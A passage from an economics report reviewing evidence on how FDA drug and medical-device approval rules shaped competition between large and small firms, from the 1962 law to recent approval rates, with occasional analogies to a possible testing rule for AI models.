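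The law may have doubled the cost of a new drug, and in the free-entry model a doubling of cost reduced the number of firms from eleven to seven. But the comparison with Britain treats each country's industry as a single unit, so it can't show which firms dropped out.

### The value of the missing drugs

The FDA first responded to the figures by saying that the decline was an illusion. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had remained fairly stable for 22 years. On this view, the law had mainly kept out marginal products, and their loss had done companies little harm.

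Experts could not agree on which drugs were important, but Grabowski and colleagues note that most academic lists showed a decline in important new drugs, as did at least one of the FDA's earlier rankings. New drugs' share of sales also fell. Drugs introduced in 1957–61 accounted for 20% of all prescription drug sales, compared with 5.5% for those introduced in 1967–71. Peltzman found that each important new drug accounted for about 0.1% of prescriptions both before and after the law. If the law had mainly kept minor products off the market, the average new drug's share should have risen.

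Peltzman also compared expert ratings of drugs from before and after the law. California and Illinois kept lists of drugs that their public assistance programmes would pay for, compiled with advice from pharmacologists. If the law had screened out poor drugs, newer drugs should have been more likely than older ones to appear on these lists. The Illinois list included 31% of the older drugs and 27% of the newer ones, too small a difference to mean much. The California list included 43% of the older drugs and 29% of the newer ones.

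Evaluations by the American Medical Association were more favourable to the law. Peltzman read them as showing that 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective or no better than a cheaper drug, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share of such drugs halved, though the result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The law may well have improved the average drug, but over the same period the number of drugs with a good rating fell from about 21 a year to 12.

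These ratings do not separate drugs by the size of their makers, so they do not show whether small companies made most of the doubtful drugs. If small companies did, their losses would partly reflect the law doing what Congress intended.

### Innovation at the largest firms

Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977) extends a chapter they published the year before and examines how new drugs were spread across firms. They counted the new chemical entities introduced in three five-year periods and the firms that introduced them. They also measured innovation in dollars, by adding up each drug's sales over its first three years. The last two rows of the table convert their percentages into dollars.

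| Measure | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |
| Four largest firms' share of new-drug sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| New-drug sales of the four largest firms | $293 million | $185 million | $354 million |
| New-drug sales of all other firms | $927 million | $554 million | $373 million |

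Before the law, the four largest firms' share of innovation roughly matched their share of the market. By 1967–71 they accounted for almost half of innovation but held about a quarter of the market. Their new drugs brought in more money than before the law, while all other firms' new drugs brought in 60% less.

Some of the fall from 51 innovating firms to 23 is to be expected, because when there are fewer drugs, fewer firms will have one. Suppose that in 1957–61, 25 firms had introduced one drug each and the other 26 had introduced eight each, for a total of 233 drugs. If the total then fell to 76, and chance alone determined which drugs were lost, about 33 firms would still have at least one. In this example, chance explains 18 of the 28 firms lost. The same problem affects another of Grabowski and Vernon's measures, the share of the four most innovative firms, which rose from 46% to 61%.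 When there are few drugs, the luckiest firms will have a larger share of them.

The share of the four largest firms by sales is better evidence. Most of their sales came from older drugs, so a single lucky discovery was unlikely to put a firm in this group. A few very successful products could still have caused much of the jump, since the whole industry introduced only 76 drugs in those five years. Grabowski and Vernon therefore compared 51 firms of all sizes. In the first two periods, firms' new-drug sales were proportional to their total sales. In 1967–71, new-drug sales increased more than proportionally with total sales among the larger firms.

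The gap between the four largest firms and the rest opened only in 1967–71. From 1957–61 to 1962–66, new-drug sales fell by similar amounts, 37% at the four largest firms and 40% at all others. A delayed effect of the law is plausible, because companies had developed many of the drugs of 1962–66 at least partly under the old rules. But the delay also leaves more time in which other changes could have caused the gap.

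Grabowski and Vernon argue that large firms coped better partly because they operated in many countries. The eight leading innovators of 1967–71 all had factories in at least eight foreign countries. Such a company could sell a new drug in Europe while the FDA was still reviewing it, earning money and learning about the drug in the meantime. American law banned the export of drugs that the FDA had not approved, so a company needed a foreign factory to do this. A smaller firm could license its drug to a foreign company instead, but finding a partner and sharing information with it reduced the gain.

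Large firms could also test drugs abroad first and drop the ones that failed. The FDA generally refused to accept foreign data, so a company had to repeat the trials in America for any drug it wanted to sell there. But fewer than one in ten drugs that entered human trials reached the market, and a multinational could run the expensive American trials only for the few that looked promising.

After the 1962 law, companies increasingly tested and launched new drugs abroad first. Of the 57 American-discovered drugs they introduced in Britain in 1960–62, 38 were already on sale in the United States. In 1972–74, only 8 of 28 were, while 18 reached the United States later or had not yet arrived. By 1974, fifteen large American companies were testing about half of their new compounds abroad first, up from almost none before 1966.

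This advantage depended on other countries having lighter rules. An AI developer could use the same strategy only if it could release a model abroad while waiting for approval at home. A small developer might find that easier than a small drug company did, because it would not need a foreign factory.

### The leaders' share of sales

Although the largest firms came to dominate innovation, their share of the market did not grow. The four largest had 26.5% of drug sales before the law and 26.1% in 1967–71. Beckman found that the law and the Senate investigation that preceded it had not made the industry more concentrated. The four largest firms' share fell from 27% in 1958 to 22% in 1963. In a separate series, which is not comparable with those figures, it fell from 25.2% in 1964 to 24.1% in 1966. The five largest firms accounted for 32.9% of prescriptions in 1962 and 32.4% in 1965.

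Beckman's explanation is that many small drug companies did no research. They sold established drugs, often under generic names, so the new rules on developing drugs cost them little. Growing sales to hospitals, which increasingly bought on price, also helped them. Large companies paid much more to comply but could afford it. The rules did the most harm to a fairly small number of firms that had limited money and were trying to keep up research programmes. The industry could lose several of these firms without much change in the leading companies' market share. Beckman still thought the law had made it harder to enter the research-based part of the industry, which was most of the market.

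Unchanged sales shares are also weaker evidence against entrenchment than they seem. New drugs made up only about 5.5% of sales by 1967–71, so a rise in the four largest firms' share of new-drug sales from 24% to 49% would raise their share of total sales by only about 1.4 percentage points. If entrenchment works through innovation, it would take many years to show up in total sales, because new drugs replace old ones gradually. Beckman's data stop four years after the law, and Grabowski and Vernon's stop nine years after.

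### Losses at small firms and gains at large ones

*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) addresses the critics' claim most directly. Thomas, one of the economists who had worked on the British comparison, estimated the effects of FDA regulation separately for companies of different sizes, measured by research spending. The study again used British productivity trends to remove changes unrelated to American regulation.

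Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest companies suffered only moderate reductions and apparently benefited overall, because their sales gains from weaker competition outweighed their research losses.

A firm can gain from a rule that makes its own research less productive if the rule also removes enough competing drugs. Suppose a large company used to introduce ten drugs in a period, each with sales of $10 million, and the new rule reduces the number to eight. If many competing drugs disappear at the same time, each of the eight might sell $14 million, raising the company's total sales from $100 million to $112 million. A small company that used to introduce five such drugs and now introduces one would see its sales fall from $50 million to $14 million, because the higher sales of its remaining drug would not make up for the loss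 of the other four.

This works much like raising rivals' costs. It also explains how Peltzman could find no harm to drug producers as a group, since the large firms' gains may have offset the small firms' losses.

Grabowski and Vernon's dollar figures fit Thomas's result, since new-drug sales rose by a fifth at the four largest firms and fell by 60% at the others. But the figures don't show that the leaders gained because competition weakened. The total market roughly doubled over the same decade, so the leaders' new drugs shrank relative to the market even as their sales rose. Peltzman found that the average important new drug kept the same share of prescriptions, which gives no sign that surviving drugs picked up the customers the missing drugs would have had. The large firms could have gained in that way while others did not, but the evidence that small firms' research fell is stronger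 than the evidence that large firms benefited.

Thomas compares only companies that did research, so the smaller ones were closer to Beckman's struggling research companies than to the firms that sold copies of old drugs. Their nearest equivalent in AI would be the developers just behind the leaders. If the law also deterred many companies from starting, it harmed competition more than Thomas's estimates imply.

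### Separating firm size from total innovation

Predictions from past demand, spending per drug and the comparison with Britain all indicate that the law substantially reduced total innovation, though their estimates differ. The British comparison is the most convincing because it accounts for worldwide causes and because its best-known flaw, that Britain also tightened its rules, makes the estimate too low.

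The same comparison is less help with firm size. To find out how much more the law harmed small firms than large ones, a researcher has to subtract the effect on large firms from the effect on small firms:

(change at small US firms − British trend) − (change at large US firms − British trend).

If researchers subtract the same British trend from the figures for small and large American firms, it cancels out when they compare the two groups. This leaves only the change in the gap between small and large American firms after 1962, with no foreign comparison. The British comparison is useful only if researchers measure Britain's trend separately for small and large firms.

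This matters because some of the worldwide causes may have hurt small firms more than large ones. If the easy discoveries were gone, companies may have needed bigger laboratories to find the next ones. More elaborate safety tests would also have cost small firms proportionately more, even if no law required them. Suppose research productivity fell tenfold at small American firms and threefold at large ones. If it also fell sixfold at small British firms and twofold at large ones, the American law would account for a factor of only 1.7 at small firms and 1.5 at large ones, and nearly all of the difference between small and large firms would have come from other causes.

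The law itself still probably shifted drug research towards large companies, though how far is uncertain. It raised the cost of each new drug, companies moved away from small markets, and multinationals could avoid some of the delay by going abroad, which small firms could not easily do. Thomas's estimates also support this conclusion. There is no comparable evidence that the law increased the leading companies' share of sales in its first decade.

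None of these studies counts new entrants directly. A firm that introduced no new drug in five years may still have been in business, and one that appears in the data for the first time may have existed for decades. The studies also don't separate the effect of requiring proof of efficacy from the effects of the 1962 law's other parts, so the size of the shift in drug research can't be used to estimate the effect of a safety test for AI models.

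## Natural experiments: what happened when approval rules were tightened or loosened

The 1962 law applied to every drug company at once, so economists had no unaffected American firms for comparison. Later changes were narrower. The FDA lightened its rules for some medical devices and kept them for others. Congress made it cheaper to copy drugs and to develop treatments for rare diseases. The FDA tightened its rules for old drugs that had never gone through modern approval.

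### Medical devices that moved to a lighter class

Congress put medical devices under the FDA's authority in 1976, and the agency sorts them into three classes by risk. The maker of a Class III device, such as a pacemaker, generally needs premarket approval supported by clinical evidence. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show only that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most makers of Class I devices only have to register with the agency. In a survey of 204 companies, mostly young ones, dealing with the FDA cost an average of $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

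Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved entire types of medical device into a less strictly regulated class. Twelve types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, moved from Class III to Class II on the agency's own initiative. A larger group, including ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I in the late 1990s. Rogers compared these types with others that stayed in their class over the same years. For the main comparison, Rogers matched each reclassified type with two others that had similar numbers of patents and new firms before the change. The two groups had followed similar trends for about a decade before the change. Its timing depended more on legal deadlines and slow paperwork than on new technology.

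The table shows the results of that comparison per device type per year. Class I devices rarely need an FDA submission, so the second group has only patent data. An asterisk marks changes that are not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Class III to II: before | Change | Class II to I: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4* |
| New devices submitted | 0.95 | +3.0 | – | – |
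| New firms submitting a device | 0.07 | +0.42 | – | – |
| Established firms submitting their first device of this type | 0.28 | +1.38 | – | – |
| New firms patenting | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Established firms patenting in this type for the first time | 1.6 | +0.6* | 2.3 | +0.3* |

Rogers describes the increase in new firms submitting devices as 600%, but the starting point was very low. Each device type attracted a new firm about once every 14 years before the change and about once every two years after it. Across the twelve types, that is an increase from less than one new firm a year to about six.

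About three-quarters of the extra companies submitting devices were established device makers moving into a new type. New firms' share of entrants rose only from 20% to 23%, compared with a rise from 71% to 83% in the patent data, possibly because many young firms patent an invention but never bring a device to market themselves. Both kinds of entrant compete with the companies already selling that type of device, so lighter rules weakened those companies' position even when the entrant was a large firm from elsewhere in the industry.

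Rogers measured a firm's experience with the regulator by the total time it had already spent waiting for approvals. After a move from Class III to Class II, submissions rose by about 850% among the least experienced quarter of firms and about 50% among the most experienced. The 850% rise again starts from a low base, but the difference is too large to ignore. Patenting also rose most among the smallest firms, although the size data cover only listed companies and so leave out most start-ups. Firm size and FDA experience were uncorrelated in these data, which suggests that inexperience is a barrier separate from size, as Carpenter's model predicts.

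The new firms were mostly real competitors. Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that only one was a subsidiary of another company. Over the next 13 years, other firms bought just two of the 20.

The effect on prices is less certain. Prices of medical procedures that use the devices did not change after moves from Class III to Class II, but Rogers could link only three of the twelve device types to procedures. After moves from Class II to Class I, prices fell by an estimated 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which is about 27%, though Rogers reports it as 32%. Rogers used a language model to match devices with procedures for this estimate. When human coders did the matching, the estimated fall was only 13%.

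### Safety, and how far the device results apply

After devices moved from Class II to Class I and no longer needed FDA clearance, hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71% relative to what the comparison groups implied. Rogers attributes this mainly to lawsuits, because manufacturers lost the legal defence that clearance had given them. Large firms improved safety most, since a small firm can go bankrupt instead of paying a huge damages claim. Replacing a review with liability therefore shifts some of the burden towards large firms.

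The results for devices moved from Class III to Class II look less reassuring. Rogers's main comparison found about three more hospitalisations a year per device type. The other two comparisons gave similar figures, but these were not statistically significant, and Rogers had too little information to adjust for growing use of the devices.

The FDA chose to loosen rules for device types that looked relatively safe and had long been on the market. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II reduces safety if the type is less than about 30 years old and improves it if the type is older. These results are weak evidence about a new technology whose faults nobody has had time to discover. They also come from loosening old rules after the industry had learned what a safe device looks like, and adding a new rule might affect entry differently.

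The benefits of testing can also outweigh its burdens on the market. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared American medical device rules with the lighter European ones and found signs that buyers learned useful information from the extra American testing. Their model included both delay and the cost of entry, and in it they could not distinguish American policy from the policy that would give buyers and sellers the greatest total benefit. That total could still be high in a market with few firms.

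### The price of being first

Device makers also face a longer review when they are the first to apply with a new kind of device. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, examined the approval times of 847 high-risk devices submitted from 1977 to 2007. The FDA gives each narrow kind of device a product code. The first device in a code spent 7.2 months longer in review than the first device submitted after the pioneer's approval. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), has the same figure.

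Only the pioneer faces this delay. When Stern left first devices out of the data, approval times no longer depended on the order of entry. The delay costs a pioneer about 7% of the $94 million it takes to bring a high-risk device to market. But the pioneer has the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years before the FDA approves a second device.

Drugs show the opposite pattern. Among 693 drugs, each later place in the queue for a disease added about 2% to the approval time, which agrees with Carpenter's prediction that early entrants get faster reviews. Stern attributes the difference to the fact that drug trials follow a standard sequence, whereas the FDA and the first maker of a new kind of device have to work out what evidence will be enough, and later device makers can then follow that example.

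To see whether unfamiliar technology caused the delay, Stern grouped heart devices by what they do. Some later implantable defibrillators, for instance, received a new product code because of a design change, although the FDA already understood how defibrillators work. Being first in a product code still added five to seven months, while being first in the broader group had no measurable effect. But there were only eight groups, and the margin of error for the broader-group estimate runs from about 12 months shorter to 10 months longer, so Stern's conclusion that novelty hardly matters is weaker than it sounds.

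There is better evidence that clear instructions help. For nine product codes of heart devices, the FDA published guidance on what an application should contain and how reviewers would judge it. Approval times for these devices fell by about 6.1 months, or 41%, compared with similar devices that had no guidance. But only 15 of the devices came after the guidance. Some slower applications from those years may also have been pending when Stern collected the data, which would make the improvement look too large.

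Small firms seem to avoid being the first to market a new type of heart device. Small private companies made up 7 to 17% of pioneers and 14 to 23% of followers, depending on the definition. These percentages come from a handful of firms, and the difference is at best borderline statistically significant. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives Stern's comparable figures for drugs, where small firms were 36 to 55% of pioneers. The two industries differ in many ways, but one would expect this contrast if device rules discourage small firms from opening new markets.

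For AI, this delay could fall on the leading developers. If they are the first to submit models with a new and dangerous capability, they will spend time working out with the regulator how to test for it, and later developers can follow the same procedure. A start-up with an unusual kind of model would face the same delay, with less money to sustain it.

### Copying drugs after 1984

A follower gains much more if it can use the pioneer's test results as well as follow its example. Before 1984, a company that wanted to copy a drug approved after 1962 generally had to prove safety and efficacy again, using its own trials or published ones. Many drugs had no generic even after their patents expired. Miller's warning about an approval route too costly for any generic maker to complete describes this period fairly well.

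Congress changed the rule in 1984 with the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, known as the Hatch-Waxman Act. The law let generic makers file an abbreviated application showing that their product has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original and is bioequivalent to it, meaning that the body absorbs both at about the same rate and to the same extent.

To test this, a company usually gives the copy and the original to a few dozen healthy volunteers and measures the drug in their blood. It calculates the ratio of the copy to the original for the total amount absorbed and for the peak level. The 90% confidence interval around each ratio has to lie between 80% and 125%. If it does, the company doesn't have to repeat the trials in patients. It can rely on what the Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act* calls "information generated and financed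 by the brand name companies".

In return, the law extended the original makers' patents (Congressional Budget Office, *How Increased Competition from Generic Drugs Has Affected Prices and Returns*, 1998). It also gave new chemical entities five years before a competitor could rely on their test results.

The free-entry model shows why reuse matters so much. In a market with S = 160 and one firm already selling a drug, a second firm would earn 160/9, or 17.8, before fixed costs. If it had to spend 20 on repeating the trials, it would stay out, and the first firm would keep its monopoly after its patent expired. If a bioequivalence test and the other costs of entry came to only 1, firms would keep entering until there were eleven, and the gap between price and unit cost would fall by five-sixths.

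Actual generic drug markets work in a broadly similar way. More firms enter markets where they expect higher profits. Prices fall as firms enter, but stay above the long-run cost of production until there are eight or more competitors.

Generics accounted for about 19% of American prescriptions in 1984 and 43% in 1996. The share is now about 90%, according to PolicyRisk, a policy reference site. The Act did not cause all of this growth, since states had changed their laws to let pharmacists substitute generics and insurers increasingly pressed patients to accept them. But copies now generally arrive soon after a patent expires and at lower prices (Congressional Research Service, 2003), as one would expect from removing duplicate trials. Generic makers still have costs, including the user fees they have paid since 2012.

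The Hatch-Waxman Act shortened the leading firms' hold on each old drug, but it did less to help new firms enter the costly business of developing new ones. Generics account for only 18% of drug spending, according to PolicyRisk. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the Act had deterred research, since the industry's research spending kept growing.

### Old drugs that suddenly needed approval

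In 2006, the FDA launched the Unapproved Drugs Initiative, which covered several thousand old products that had never gone through modern approval, some of them on sale since before 1938. Manufacturers had to prove that these drugs were safe and effective or stop selling them. The first company to win approval for a drug could receive market exclusivity, a period in which the FDA would not approve a competing version. Gunter and colleagues concluded that the initiative had raised prices and reduced competition, according to Healio's *FDA's Unapproved Drug Initiative decreased market competition* (2021).

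The best-known case is colchicine, a very old remedy for gout. Several companies sold it without FDA approval for about nine cents a tablet. One of them, URL Pharma, ran a week-long trial in 185 patients and in 2009 won approval for its brand, Colcrys. The company received three years of exclusivity for gout attacks and seven for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease. The FDA then ordered the unapproved versions off the market. The price rose about fiftyfold, to almost $5 a tablet.

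The trial usefully showed that a low dose worked about as well as the traditional high dose and caused fewer side effects. But only one seller remained because the exclusive rights and the order to withdraw unapproved versions prevented other manufacturers from competing, not because of the trial's cost. A week-long study of 185 patients is small by the drug industry's standards, and other manufacturers could have paid for one.

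In the free-entry model, a test that doubled the fixed cost left seven sellers. Exclusivity leaves only one, however little the test costs, and makes the gap between price and unit cost four times as large as with seven. But exclusivity depended on the testing rule for its effect. It only stops the FDA from approving competitors, so it would have been worth little if unapproved tablets could have stayed on sale.

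An earlier case shows that requiring approval need not create a single seller if approval does not shut out other applicants. In 1997, the FDA told manufacturers of levothyroxine, an old thyroid medicine, that they needed approval. The requirement to prove safety and efficacy was much the same as for colchicine. The FDA gave manufacturers several years to comply and let existing products stay on sale in the meantime. The first approval came in 2000, other makers soon won approval too, and patients still had several brands to choose from.

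In *The FDA Unapproved Drugs Initiative*, Ravi Gupta and colleagues compared prices and shortages of 34 drugs in the two years before the FDA's action or a voluntary approval with those in the two years after. Prices rose by a median of 37%. The median time in shortage increased from 31 days to 217, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Nearly nine in ten of the drugs that gained approval relied on published research or bioequivalence studies, with no new clinical trials. So the direct cost of testing was probably modest for most of these drugs, and the price increases came largely from the loss of competitors.

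The study has no comparison group, and drug shortages were increasing across the United States around 2011. The FDA objected that the study did not consider the initiative's broader impact, according to Citeline's *Drug Price Hikes, Shortages Follow FDA Crackdown On Unapproved Drugs*. The median also does not show the large differences between drugs. The hospital association AHA reported that Vizient, which negotiates purchases for hospitals, examined four drugs whose prices rose by between 525% and 1,644% after approval. Vizient's members want lower prices, and four drugs are not a representative sample, but these increases show that colchicine was not the only extreme case.

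The US health department announced the end of the initiative in November 2020. It blamed the initiative for price spikes and shortages, according to Citeline's *US FDA’s Unapproved Drug Initiative Nixed*. The next administration withdrew that decision in 2021.

### Help for rare-disease drugs

URL Pharma's seven years of exclusivity came from the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which Congress had written for a different purpose, to encourage companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. Few companies had done so, because sales to a small group of patients could not cover the cost of trials. In the free-entry model, S was too small to cover F even for one firm.

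The Orphan Drug Act kept the requirement to prove safety and efficacy but lowered companies' costs and raised their potential revenue. A tax credit initially covered half the cost of clinical trials, and the FDA could also give research grants. Successful drugs received seven years of market exclusivity. The Act now covers drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans, and some drugs for more common diseases that could not recover their costs.

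American companies brought fewer than ten drugs for rare diseases to market in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act, and they have introduced hundreds since. The economist Wesley Yin found a lasting increase in new clinical trials for the more common of the rare diseases, but only a temporary one for the rarest. This fits the theory that fixed costs discourage development most in the smallest markets, and it suggests that sharing the cost of a test may not be enough where there are very few customers.

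The Act helped some young companies become established. Genentech, then a small biotechnology firm, won approval for a human growth hormone in 1985 and received seven years of exclusivity. Eli Lilly, a large drug company, entered in 1987 with a version that differed by one amino acid, which the FDA treated as a different drug. Other firms with either version had to wait. Exclusivity first protected a newcomer from larger rivals and later protected both companies from other newcomers.

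It is hard to say how much the Act helped small firms in general, because genetic engineering was creating new biotechnology companies in the same years, and many would have looked for rare-disease treatments anyway. The tax credit was worth little to a start-up without taxable profits. Exclusivity probably mattered more, because investors could count on it before the company had earned anything.

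### Reusing results and granting exclusive rights

Approval rules had very different effects on competition depending on whether later firms could use earlier test results and whether approval brought exclusivity.

| Rule change | Could later firms rely on earlier results? | Exclusive right after approval | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, Class III to II | Partly, by showing equivalence | None | More new and established firms |
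| Devices, Class II to I | Most needed no review | None | More new firms, lower procedure prices |
| Hatch-Waxman Act | Yes, after a waiting period | 180 days for some first generics | Many more generics |
| Orphan Drug Act | Not for the same drug and disease during exclusivity | Seven years | More drugs, but often one seller of each |
| Unapproved Drugs Initiative | Often, from published research | Three to seven years for some drugs | Fewer sellers, higher prices |

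The Unapproved Drugs Initiative shows that cheap evidence does not guarantee competition. Most applicants could rely on published research, but exclusivity could still keep competitors out. Hatch-Waxman also uses exclusivity, but it gives a generic firm 180 days as a reward for challenging a patent, and other generics can enter soon afterwards.

Confidential test results can shield approved manufacturers from competition, much as exclusivity does. The FDA took about ten years to move daily-wear contact lenses from Class III to Class II after deciding internally to do so, largely because the evidence it needed was in those manufacturers' confidential applications. During that time, each new competitor had to go through the full Class III process, although the FDA already had much of the evidence that would have justified an easier one.

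If competitors can immediately reuse test results for free, a company may wait for another to pay for the first test. Lawmakers gave drug companies exclusive rights partly to solve this problem. An AI developer needs this reward less, because it would test its own model to sell it and a competitor cannot copy that model just by reading the test results. For the same reason, one developer's results may be of little use to another.

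The fiftyfold increase in colchicine's price is a poor guide to the effects of an AI testing rule that grants no exclusive rights, because exclusivity blocked even competitors that passed testing, which such a rule would not do. The device reclassifications are a closer comparison, because they changed the burden of approval without giving any company the sole right to sell.

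## Large and small drug firms today: review times and the origin of new drugs

Large drug companies get new drugs through FDA review faster than small ones, and more of their applications succeed. Yet small companies now discover most new drugs and launch nearly half of those that reach the American market. An approval system can put small firms at a disadvantage without keeping them out. Whether it has entrenched the large ones depends on how big the disadvantage is and on who ends up controlling the drugs.

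### Faster reviews for larger firms

Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, examined 766 new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA from 1979 to 2000. They measured a firm's size by its worldwide sales in the year it applied. After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved more than 40% of applications from the largest firms (sales above $13.4 billion) but only 15% of applications from small firms. About a quarter of the small firms' drugs never won approval.

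Most earlier studies had left out drugs that the FDA had not approved. This hid much of the gap between large and small firms, because applications that failed or dragged on for years never entered the data. When Carpenter and colleagues included such drugs, the estimated effect of firm size roughly doubled. A firm with $5.8 billion in sales could then expect to wait about two months less than one with $2.1 billion, in a process that took 29 months on average. The expected difference between a firm with no sales, such as a start-up with nothing on the market, and the very largest firm was two years.

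Part of the advantage comes from large firms' longer record with the FDA, as Carpenter's theoretical model predicts. A firm with six more past submissions could expect a review about three months shorter. Controlling for past submissions reduced the effect of sales by 31%, and controlling for both past submissions and mergers reduced it by about half. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that familiarity explains 30 to 55% of the advantage.

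The lower figure is safer to rely on. Merged firms waited seven months less than others, which the study attributes to the combination of two good reputations. But it also argues that a merger at first makes the FDA less sure what to expect. In the study's fuller models, the extra benefit that merged firms get from experience shrinks and then changes sign.

Experience also seems to explain much more of the gap before 1992, when Congress introduced user fees, than after. The table shows the study's estimates, converted into the percentage by which a review shortens when a firm's sales double. Experience here includes mergers.

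| Applications | Shorter review when sales double | Same, at equal experience | Share that experience explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1979–2000 | 4.6% | 2.5% | 46% |
| Before the 1992 law | 5.0% | 1.9% | 63% |
| After the 1992 law | 4.7% | 4.4% | 7% |

The margins of error are too wide to show that the two periods differ. Still, the last row suggests that large firms had some other advantage by the 1990s, perhaps better drugs or better-prepared applications. The study did not measure either directly.

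The same study estimates that the disease a drug treats explains a further 15 to 20% of the advantage. Drugs for diseases with more coverage in the Washington Post got faster reviews, and large firms may be better at choosing diseases with well-organised patients. The estimate is rough because only 184 drugs had all the necessary data. The first drug for a disease also got through review about two months faster than the tenth, but that difference disappeared after adjusting for the broad field of medicine.

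Carpenter and colleagues found no consistent sign of political influence. Foreign firms, which cannot legally contribute to American election campaigns, waited about two months less than domestic ones. Older firms waited longer than younger ones, although one might expect a captured agency to protect them. Firms that spent more on lobbying did get faster reviews, but this link largely disappeared once the model controlled for their earlier submissions.

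These tests of influence are indirect. The lobbying figures date from 1997 and 1998, but the study used them for applications going back to 1979. A foreign multinational with American factories may also have plenty of influence in Washington. The results count against the simplest version of capture, in which a company buys a quick approval, but they can't rule out influence over the rules for clinical trials. That influence would affect which drugs firms submit, and the study includes only submitted drugs. If small firms abandon more projects because they expect a hard review, their true disadvantage is larger than these estimates.

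The economist Mary Olson (1997) studied applications from 1990 to 1992 and found that the FDA's reviews were shorter for firms that were less diversified and spent more on research. In her explanation, reviewers can't observe a drug's quality directly, so they treat the firm's characteristics as signals of it. A specialised start-up could benefit from that, whereas newcomers would have no such advantage under Carpenter's familiarity theory.

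Olson later found that the firm advantage had disappeared, and suggested the 1992 law had removed the FDA's reasons to rely on such signals. Carpenter and colleagues found that the benefit of each earlier submission halved after the law, but the benefit of size hardly changed. These findings could both be right if the FDA now handles successful applications at about the same speed regardless of who submits them, while small firms' applications more often fail or need a second attempt.

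### The gap in more recent decisions

Later evidence on approval rates fits that explanation. The FDA hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to find out why only some applications win approval at the first attempt. The firm's *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance* (2006) covered 77 new drugs submitted in fiscal years 2002 to 2004. Large American companies won approval at the first attempt about twice as often as small biotechnology companies with no earlier approvals.

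In the text of its results, the FDA reports that 51% of 47 applications from companies with an earlier approval succeeded on the first attempt, compared with 30% of 20 from companies without one. Four more successes would have raised the newcomers' rate to 50%, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

According to the evaluation, small companies lacked staff with American regulatory experience and managed their applications poorly. Part of the problem was therefore the firms' inexperience with the regulator, which an agency can address, rather than the regulator's unfamiliarity with them. Among applicants who had met the FDA after their phase 2 trials, 52% succeeded at the first attempt, compared with 29% of those who had not. Better-run companies may be more likely to ask for a meeting, but the finding agrees with Stern's result that published guidance sped up device approvals.

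Small firms' lower approval rates have evidently persisted despite a general improvement in reviews. From 2021 to April 2023, the FDA approved almost 80% of new drugs from the biggest companies and 60% of those from everyone else, according to Pink Sheet's *Big Pharma Companies Have Higher US FDA Approval Percentage Than Everybody Else*. First-attempt approvals had already risen from 54.8% of applications received in fiscal years 2008–12 to 79.5% under a new review programme, according to the FDA's *PDUFA V Program Assessment, Final Report* (2017).

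Pink Sheet's comparison does not adjust for the kind of drug or the strength of the evidence. A large company can drop a doubtful drug and move on to another, but a company with only one drug has a strong incentive to submit it anyway. Some of the 20-point gap may therefore exist because small firms submit weaker drugs, not because the approval process disadvantages them.

### Who discovers drugs and who launches them

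The 15 biggest companies accounted for a little more than a quarter of the decisions in Pink Sheet's count. Even with their higher success rate, that works out to about a third of approvals. Most of the other applicants were small or mid-sized.

IQVIA, a company that sells data and research services to the drug industry, regularly publishes figures on small drug companies' activities. It defines small companies as those with annual sales below $500 million and research spending below $200 million, though it sometimes requires only one of the two. The table combines figures from the IQVIA Institute's *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S.* (2025) with IQVIA's clinical trial figure for small companies with no product on sale.

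| Small firms' share | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs worldwide that they originated | 43.5% (2005–09) | 65% (2020–24) |
| New drugs in the US that they launched | 32% (2015–19) | 46% (2020–24) |
| Clinical trials started by those with no sales | 42% (2015) | 66% (2024) |

The 65% includes drugs sold only in China, and without them it is 58%. The rise in launches may also be partly an effect of IQVIA's method, which sorts companies by their size in 2024 except when counting who originated a drug. A small company that launched a drug in 2016 and then grew large would therefore count as large. But other sources also show small firms launching many drugs. Evaluate's *Biotech Sponsors Dominate 2024 FDA Approvals* attributes almost two-thirds of that year's approvals to biotechnology companies, although large and mid-sized drug companies had just over half the year before.

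Small companies used to hand over most of their drugs to partners before launch, but by 2018 they were launching 55% of the drugs they had originated since 2013, according to IQVIA's *Emerging and established biopharma renegotiate the value of clinical innovation* (2019). Citeline's *IQVIA Notes Increasing Share Of Deals Between Smaller Biopharmas* reports that about two-thirds of deals in the industry are now between two small companies.

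### Why small companies sell

A small company can sell itself to a larger one or license its drug, usually for an upfront payment and further payments as the drug passes each stage of development. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed 16,015 drug projects that began between 1989 and 2010. More than half of the 4,637 companies behind them originated only one drug, so they had no other product to pay for its trials.

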